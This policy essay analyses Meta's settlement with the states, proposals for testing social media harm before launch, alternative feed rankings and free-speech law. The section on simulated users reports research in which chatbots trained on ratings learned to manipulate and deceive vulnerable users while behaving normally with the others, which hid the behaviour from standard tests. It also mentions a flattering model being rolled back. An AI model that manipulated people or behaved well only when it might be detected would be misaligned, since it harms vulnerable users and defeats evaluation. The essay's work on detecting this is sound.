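About $12 billion of the settlement is guaranteed. Most of the rest, roughly $5.3 billion, depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar restrictions, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Bansal and Hendrix name the rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snap. They could accept the restrictions through their own settlements or verified voluntary compliance, or new laws could impose them. Meta would then pay the extra money, lengthen its night block and tighten its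 daily limit.

Platformer reports that the two-hour limit and the block on night-time notifications will end early, after five years, unless YouTube and TikTok adopt the same restrictions. A new competitor could also disrupt the arrangement if it has at least five million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

Meta argues that one company cannot solve the problem alone. In an open letter to TikTok and YouTube, it wrote that the protections "will only be truly effective" if those platforms introduce them too. Meta has a sound reason for saying this, because a 15-year-old whom Instagram shuts out at midnight can open TikTok instead. Meta then loses usage without the teenager getting more sleep. Biedscheid had the same worry when he declined to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll.

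But some of the benefit does not depend on rivals adopting the block too. If half of the teenagers blocked at midnight moved to another app and half went to bed, the block would still help the second half. Meta and the states could measure this by staggering the block's introduction at random and asking teenagers about their sleep and use of other apps. If sleep improved, it would be hard to justify letting the limit lapse after five years just because TikTok had not copied it.

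The terms also give the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors, because Meta would pay billions more if those companies came under new restrictions. AEI lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms of the deal, meaning that a company may have used a lawsuit to shape the rules for its rivals. That concern is reasonable where a rule suits Meta's products better than its rivals' products. It is weaker for a limit on night-time use, which would protect teenagers on any of these apps and which Meta has agreed to follow first.

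## Proposals for testing harm before launch

Neither Meta's settlement with the states nor European law requires a company to show by experiment that a new ranking formula will not make its feed harder to leave. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to fill this gap, mostly by adding questions about harm to the A/B tests and holdouts that companies already run.

### Health questions in ordinary A/B tests

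Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, base their proposal on public health. Nineteenth-century reformers had a clear goal, fewer deaths, so they could judge whether a measure worked before anyone fully understood why. Lubin and Gilbert would leave companies free to design their products until a product measurably harms the health of a group of users.

Testing would begin with mental health and trust in other people, because people of all political views think both matter. A company's experiments would include short, established questionnaires, such as a two-question depression screen and the standard survey question on whether most people can be trusted. Evaluators with no financial interest in the result, probably from universities or non-profits, would analyse the answers.

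For a major new feature, the company would survey people during the launch test. Small changes would not have to pass individually, as long as together they did no harm. To check this, the company would compare each product team's holdout group with other users, usually every quarter. It could also keep a holdout from the product as a whole. If users on the current version were doing worse, the company would return them to the last version it had tested.

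A bad result from the whole-product holdout would not show which change caused it, and rolling back every change would also remove improvements that people liked. The team holdouts would narrow the search, so the company might need to undo only one team's work.

Testing is expensive, and a rule written for Meta could crush a start-up. Lubin and Gilbert therefore suggest duties that grow with the number of monthly users:

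| Monthly users | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for measuring possible harms |
| 10 million | Collect data on those harms consistently |
| 50 million | Pass an assessment of the whole product every quarter |
| 100 million | Pass an assessment every month, and test specific launches in any part of the product with at least 50 million users |

This spares small firms but leaves a gap. A companion chatbot with two million devoted users could do a lot of harm, yet its maker would only have to write a plan. Lower thresholds for products that offer a relationship, or that have many users under 18, would narrow the gap.

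The monthly assessments are also too frequent for questionnaires about depression. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in mood a tenth as large as the gain from leaving Instagram takes about 930,000 answers in each of two groups, or 1.86 million in total. If one person in a hundred responds, a product with 100 million users would get only a million answers, even if the company invited everyone. A monthly survey could reveal a very large fall in mood, but not a slow decline.

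### Holdouts that last a year

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts continuously, each lasting at least 12 months, and to start a new group every year. The platform would freeze each group's version of the product and compare the group with other users on how many still used the product daily, what they said about their experience, and broader outcomes such as well-being. It would publish the overall results, and an independent auditor would check the experiment every year.

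No result would force a rollback, so the pressure on a company would come from publicity. If users who had not received the past year's product changes were happier than other users, the company would be expected to explain why. It would not have to reveal the individual changes, which it may want to hide from competitors.

Because a year is a long time to go without a safety fix, Moehring and colleagues let platforms give the holdout group any change that is meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as worsening eating disorders, and does not increase engagement or revenue. TikTok's 2021 update against filter bubbles looks like such a change, so under these rules TikTok would not have had to withhold it from 15 million people.

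A platform could rig the comparison by not regularly retraining the holdout's ranking model on new data. The old feed would then get steadily worse and make the new one look good, so the auditor would have to inspect both systems. Platforms would also define their own measures of harm, and a company could pick vague questions whose answers hardly ever change. Moehring and colleagues recommend measures that outside researchers have validated, and a regulator could make some of those compulsory.

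Holdouts also miss harm that spreads between people. If a new feature makes a school's group chats crueller, pupils in the holdout suffer too, and the comparison shows no difference. A company could assign whole schools or towns to one version, much as Meta tried to do with connected users when it hid like counts, but would then have fewer independent groups to compare.

The results of a holdout arrive after launch, when millions of people already have the change. Delaying every change for a year would hold back useful ones as well, so a company would have to combine a short test before launch with a long holdout afterwards, and decide in advance what result would make it roll back.

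Moehring and colleagues would also make platforms publish the metrics by which they judge their product teams. An auditor would have to check these disclosures too, since a company could publish one set of targets and use another. To protect trade secrets, platforms would publish only which quarter of the range each ranking weight falls in. Readers could see that comments count for a lot, but might not see their weight rise from 15 points to 30.

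### Outside researchers inside the company

In 2021 Knott and colleagues proposed that governments ask companies to add measures of harm to A/B tests they were already running. They were working for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that advises its member governments. Users would notice no difference, because the companies would run the tests anyway. An outside researcher would join the company's engineers under a non-disclosure agreement and check that the study followed its design. The company and the researchers would publish the results as a scientific paper.

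The New Zealand government invited one company to take part in a study of terrorist and violent extremist content, on which companies and governments had cooperated since the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch. The method would also suit studies of compulsive use. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Twitter informally offered to run the study, but the first talks about doing so with privacy-protecting software did not continue. It adds that the American and New Zealand governments then announced a broader project with Twitter and Microsoft, shortly before Elon Musk took over Twitter. A voluntary scheme like this depends on the continued support of the company's owners.

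The 2022 proposal includes pre-registration, meaning the hypothesis and method are recorded before the study starts so that the company cannot quietly drop an unwelcome result. When the plan was discussed, companies and citizens' groups asked whether users would need to give extra consent and whether outside researchers should see private data. Companies also doubted that software built to improve products could easily measure other effects. The privacy concern is a good reason to keep individual records on the company's systems. The consent objection is weaker, because the company would be experimenting on the same people for its own purposes anyway.

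*Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes compulsory harm testing for companies that lose or settle lawsuits. The company would keep a holdout group of users who receive no product changes, add measures of harm to its experiments, and show outside researchers the results and its teams' goals. The researchers would also survey users of the company's platform and its rivals for several years, without relying on the company's data. They would pay particular attention to the heaviest users, perhaps the top 1% or 0.1%. These researchers would see how a company weighs harm against growth in any launch, whereas the auditor in Meta's 2026 settlement mainly checks the protections Meta promised.

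| Proposal | Who runs the test | Who pays | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubin and Gilbert | The company | Mainly the company | Independent evaluators |
| Moehring and colleagues | The company | The company | The public, after an independent audit |
| Knott and colleagues | Company engineers and an outside researcher | The company, within agreed limits | Readers of a published paper |
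| Lubin and colleagues | The company, with separate surveys by outside researchers | The researchers' money comes from the settlement or judgment | The researchers, who report to the court |

All four proposals would produce documents that a plaintiff's lawyer could use, so a company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to investigate whether its product does harm. A Meta employee worried about leaks from Project Mercury for a similar reason. Compulsory tests would reduce this problem because every large company would have to investigate the same questions. They would not help with voluntary research, in which an employee may be the first to notice a new kind of harm.

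American courts generally cannot use the confidential reports on medical errors that hospitals send to patient-safety organisations. Similar protection might encourage technology companies to do more research. But broad protection would have hidden much of what the public knows about Instagram's like counts and TikTok's screen-time limit. A narrower rule could protect only findings that the company publishes promptly and acts on.

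### Making the company show that harm is small

A company that checks for harm will usually launch unless the test finds a statistically significant increase in harm. A small or careless survey will rarely find one, so the company benefits from measuring badly. It could instead launch only if the upper confidence limit on the harm is below a margin set in advance. This is the non-inferiority test described earlier for Meta's time limits, applied to harm.

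US drug regulators adopted a rule of this kind for new diabetes drugs in 2008. To win approval, a manufacturer had to rule out an 80% increase in heart attacks and similar events. It then usually had to run a longer study to rule out a 30% increase. A social media company could similarly meet a loose limit before launch and a tighter one after a year-long holdout.

Suppose a company surveys users in an A/B test and estimates that a new feed raises compulsive use by 0.10 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.07 (all numbers here are invented). The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance. The company may launch only if it can rule out a rise of 0.20 points or more.

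upper limit = 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.07 ≈ 0.215

Suppose a test estimates that a change causes 0.10 points of harm, with a standard error of 0.07, and the company will launch only if the upper limit on harm is below a margin of 0.20 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.07 = 0.215, which is above the margin, so the company delays the launch. Under this rule, a change with a true effect of exactly 0.20 points would pass only 5% of the time. An ordinary significance test would divide 0.10 by 0.07 to get 1.43, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the company would report no significant harm and launch.

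The company could then improve the feed or collect more answers. If 3% of users report compulsive use on the old version, a standard error of 0.07 requires about 120,000 answers per group. With just over 160,000, the same estimate would pass. The next table shows how often each rule would allow a launch:

| Answers per group | True effect on compulsive use | Launch if no significant harm | Launch if upper limit is below 0.20 |
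|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | 98% | 21% |
| 10,000 | Rise of 0.20 points | 87% | 5% |
| 120,000 | None | 98% | 89% |
| 120,000 | Rise of 0.20 points | 19% | 5% |

With a small survey, the ordinary rule lets most harmful changes through, while the stricter rule blocks most harmless ones. A company that wants to launch therefore has a reason to pay for a precise measurement under the stricter rule.

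**Setting the margin.** For a product with 100 million users, a margin of 0.20 percentage points is 200,000 people, so a company should not set the margin alone. Ten changes that each stayed just within the margin could together increase harm by almost two points. A regulator could prevent this by also limiting the total increase for the year and checking it with a holdout group. A company might also repeat a failed test until it passed. Five independent attempts would raise the chance of approving a change at the margin from 5% to about 23%, so the company would have to register each test in advance and report all of them.

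The rule is hardest for small firms to meet. A product with a million users and a 1% response rate would get about 5,000 answers per group, and even a harmless change would pass only about 15% of the time. Widening the margin to one percentage point would raise that to about 90%. Each user would face more risk, but far fewer people would be exposed than with a large product.

In their work on extremist content, Knott and colleagues distinguish endpoint metrics from pathway metrics. Endpoint metrics record the harm itself, such as searches for terrorist videos, but the harm is so rare that a test may miss a change in it. Pathway metrics record more common behaviour that may lead to the harm. For compulsive use, a survey of people who cannot control their use is close to an endpoint metric, and use after midnight is a pathway metric.

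Lubin and colleagues would use intermediate measures in company experiments and leave long-term health mostly to the outside surveys. They cite an Instagram survey in which 21% of users aged 13 to 15 had seen something in the past week that made them feel worse about themselves, and 11% said someone had bullied them. Detecting a rise in the first figure from 21% to 22.4% takes about 14,000 answers per group, compared with 118,000 for a proportionally equal rise in compulsive use, from 3.0% to 3.2%. The company would still have to show that feeling worse in this way predicts lasting harm, for example by questioning the same people a year later.

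### Changing what the feed is trying to achieve

A launch rule can stop a harmful change, but teams will keep proposing changes that hold people's attention if the company still ranks posts by predicted engagement. Some researchers have therefore tested other ranking goals.

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with one based on what users said they wanted to see. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tweets made them feel angry or sad. Ranking by stated preference reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more content from their own political side. People judged individual tweets, so the comparison shows what they approved of but not how months of either feed would affect them.

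Platforms can also rank posts by predicted survey answers, as Facebook did in a weakened form with the answer "bad for the world". But survey answers become less useful as a test once a company trains its ranking model on them, since the model may learn to favour posts that please the people who answer surveys. A company should reserve some questions for testing, and an outside body could ask them.

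Surveys catch problems that companies' own definitions miss. Lubin and colleagues contrast the Instagram bullying figure with a Facebook report that only 0.08% of content views were of posts that broke its bullying rules. The figures measure different things and come from different apps, but they are easier to reconcile than they look, because someone who sees 500 posts a day would encounter nearly three rule-breaking posts a week at Facebook's rate.

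The largest independent test of alternative rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 adults in the United States who agreed to install a browser extension, which changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. The platforms did not have to cooperate. The researchers randomly assigned people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which they had chosen through a competition:

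| Alternative | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model predicted both parties' supporters would value |
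| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources on topics that suited the user |

Across the five, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and this result passed only the ordinary 5% threshold, so it might not survive a correction for the number of tests. An earlier experiment on X found a similar fall of 2.1 points, which makes the result more believable.

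The effect on engagement was small. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X suggests that ranking for engagement does not always maximise it, so a company could sometimes improve its feed without reducing use. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

The alternative feeds did not detectably affect well-being, but users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes feeds. The researchers suggest that negative news can be upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones was the most promising of the five, because it reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly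 worsening users' experience.

Even that version would not automatically pass the launch rule, because finding no significant effect on well-being does not rule out a harmful one. The researchers mainly aimed to reduce political hostility, and their reported results do not include compulsive use. A company adopting one of these feeds would still have to check whether people slept less or struggled to stop using it.

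A real launch could also have larger effects than the experiment. If every user had the new ranking, politicians and publishers might write less hostile posts to reach them, just as the Polish party said it had become more negative after Facebook's 2018 change. The experiment could not measure this because the browser extension changed only the participants' feeds.

### Simulated users for chatbots

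Chatbot companies can test how a model behaves without putting anyone at risk by having another model play the user. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues used simulated users to study chatbots trained on user feedback. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive these users for better ratings. When only a small minority of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed this behaviour.

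OpenAI's rollback of a flattering model the following April showed that training on ratings could also cause trouble in a real product, although flattery is a milder fault than targeted manipulation. The experiment also shows that an average score is a poor release gate, because a chatbot may behave badly only with lonely or suggestible people. To detect this, a developer has to simulate many such people and set a separate limit for them.

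Later benchmarks test for manipulation more directly. DarkBench, published in 2025, scores chatbots' replies for six manipulative patterns, including flattery and false friendship that encourages people to return. A shared benchmark lets outsiders compare companies, but developers can train their models to pass a fixed set of prompts. Simulated conversations, such as OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance, are harder to prepare for because each chatbot reply changes what the simulated user says next.

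The launch rule suits these tests because more simulated conversations cost little. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant after its emotional-reliance test found a statistically insignificant rise of 3.2 percentage points in bad replies. If the company used the usual 5% threshold, the upper limit on that rise must have been at least 5.9 points. With almost any reasonable margin, the rule would have required OpenAI to run more conversations before launch.

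OpenAI's experiments with real users had given the opposite result, so a company should decide before testing which result counts if the two disagree. Otherwise it can choose the more favourable one.

A company would need a staged release and a holdout to measure a chatbot's effects on people. Lubin and Gilbert propose extending their population-health assessments to generative AI in large search engines, and the same method would work for a chatbot. The company could ask people how much they rely on the chatbot after one month and again after six.

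### Free speech and California's law on addictive feeds

In the United States, companies can challenge many of these proposals under the First Amendment. Lubin and colleagues list state laws that courts have provisionally blocked, including ones that required companies to assess privacy risks to children or report on content moderation. Moehring and colleagues wrote their proposals for the United States narrowly for this reason. They recommend that only other countries impose a general duty to measure harm to at-risk groups and publish the results.

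A settlement can avoid some of these disputes because the company agrees to its terms. Tobacco companies accepted marketing restrictions similar to ones that courts had struck down when states imposed them by law. But the two sides negotiate a settlement with little public or expert input, and it binds only the companies that sign.

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) targets feeds that a platform personalises using a person's past behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, reports that platforms may not show such feeds to minors without verifiable parental consent. The law also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day, and from 2027 platforms must assess whether users are minors.

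Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these parts of the law, arguing that curating a feed is a form of speech. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated content moderation as protected expression. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused, ruling that the companies were unlikely to win. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that a company makes a value judgement when it bans posts about self-harm, but not when it shows cat videos because a model predicts the user will watch them.

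The next day, in the New Mexico case, Judge Biedscheid declined to restrict Meta's recommendations, partly because doing so might violate the First Amendment. Davila's ruling is preliminary and the companies could still win, so American law on the subject is unsettled for now.

The mirror comparison fits a feed that ranks posts only by predicted engagement. Real formulas also include judgements about quality, and a company could argue that these make its feed expressive. A feed that promotes compassion and demotes outrage would have an even stronger claim to protection, so a state might find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to require a particular replacement.

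A launch rule based on compulsive use would fit Davila's reasoning fairly well, because it would not favour any message and would leave the company free to choose another design. Requiring the company to publish its test results raises a separate legal question, because the company could object that the state was forcing it to speak. A state could reduce that risk by requiring companies to give the results to a regulator instead, but parents and outside researchers would then see less of them.
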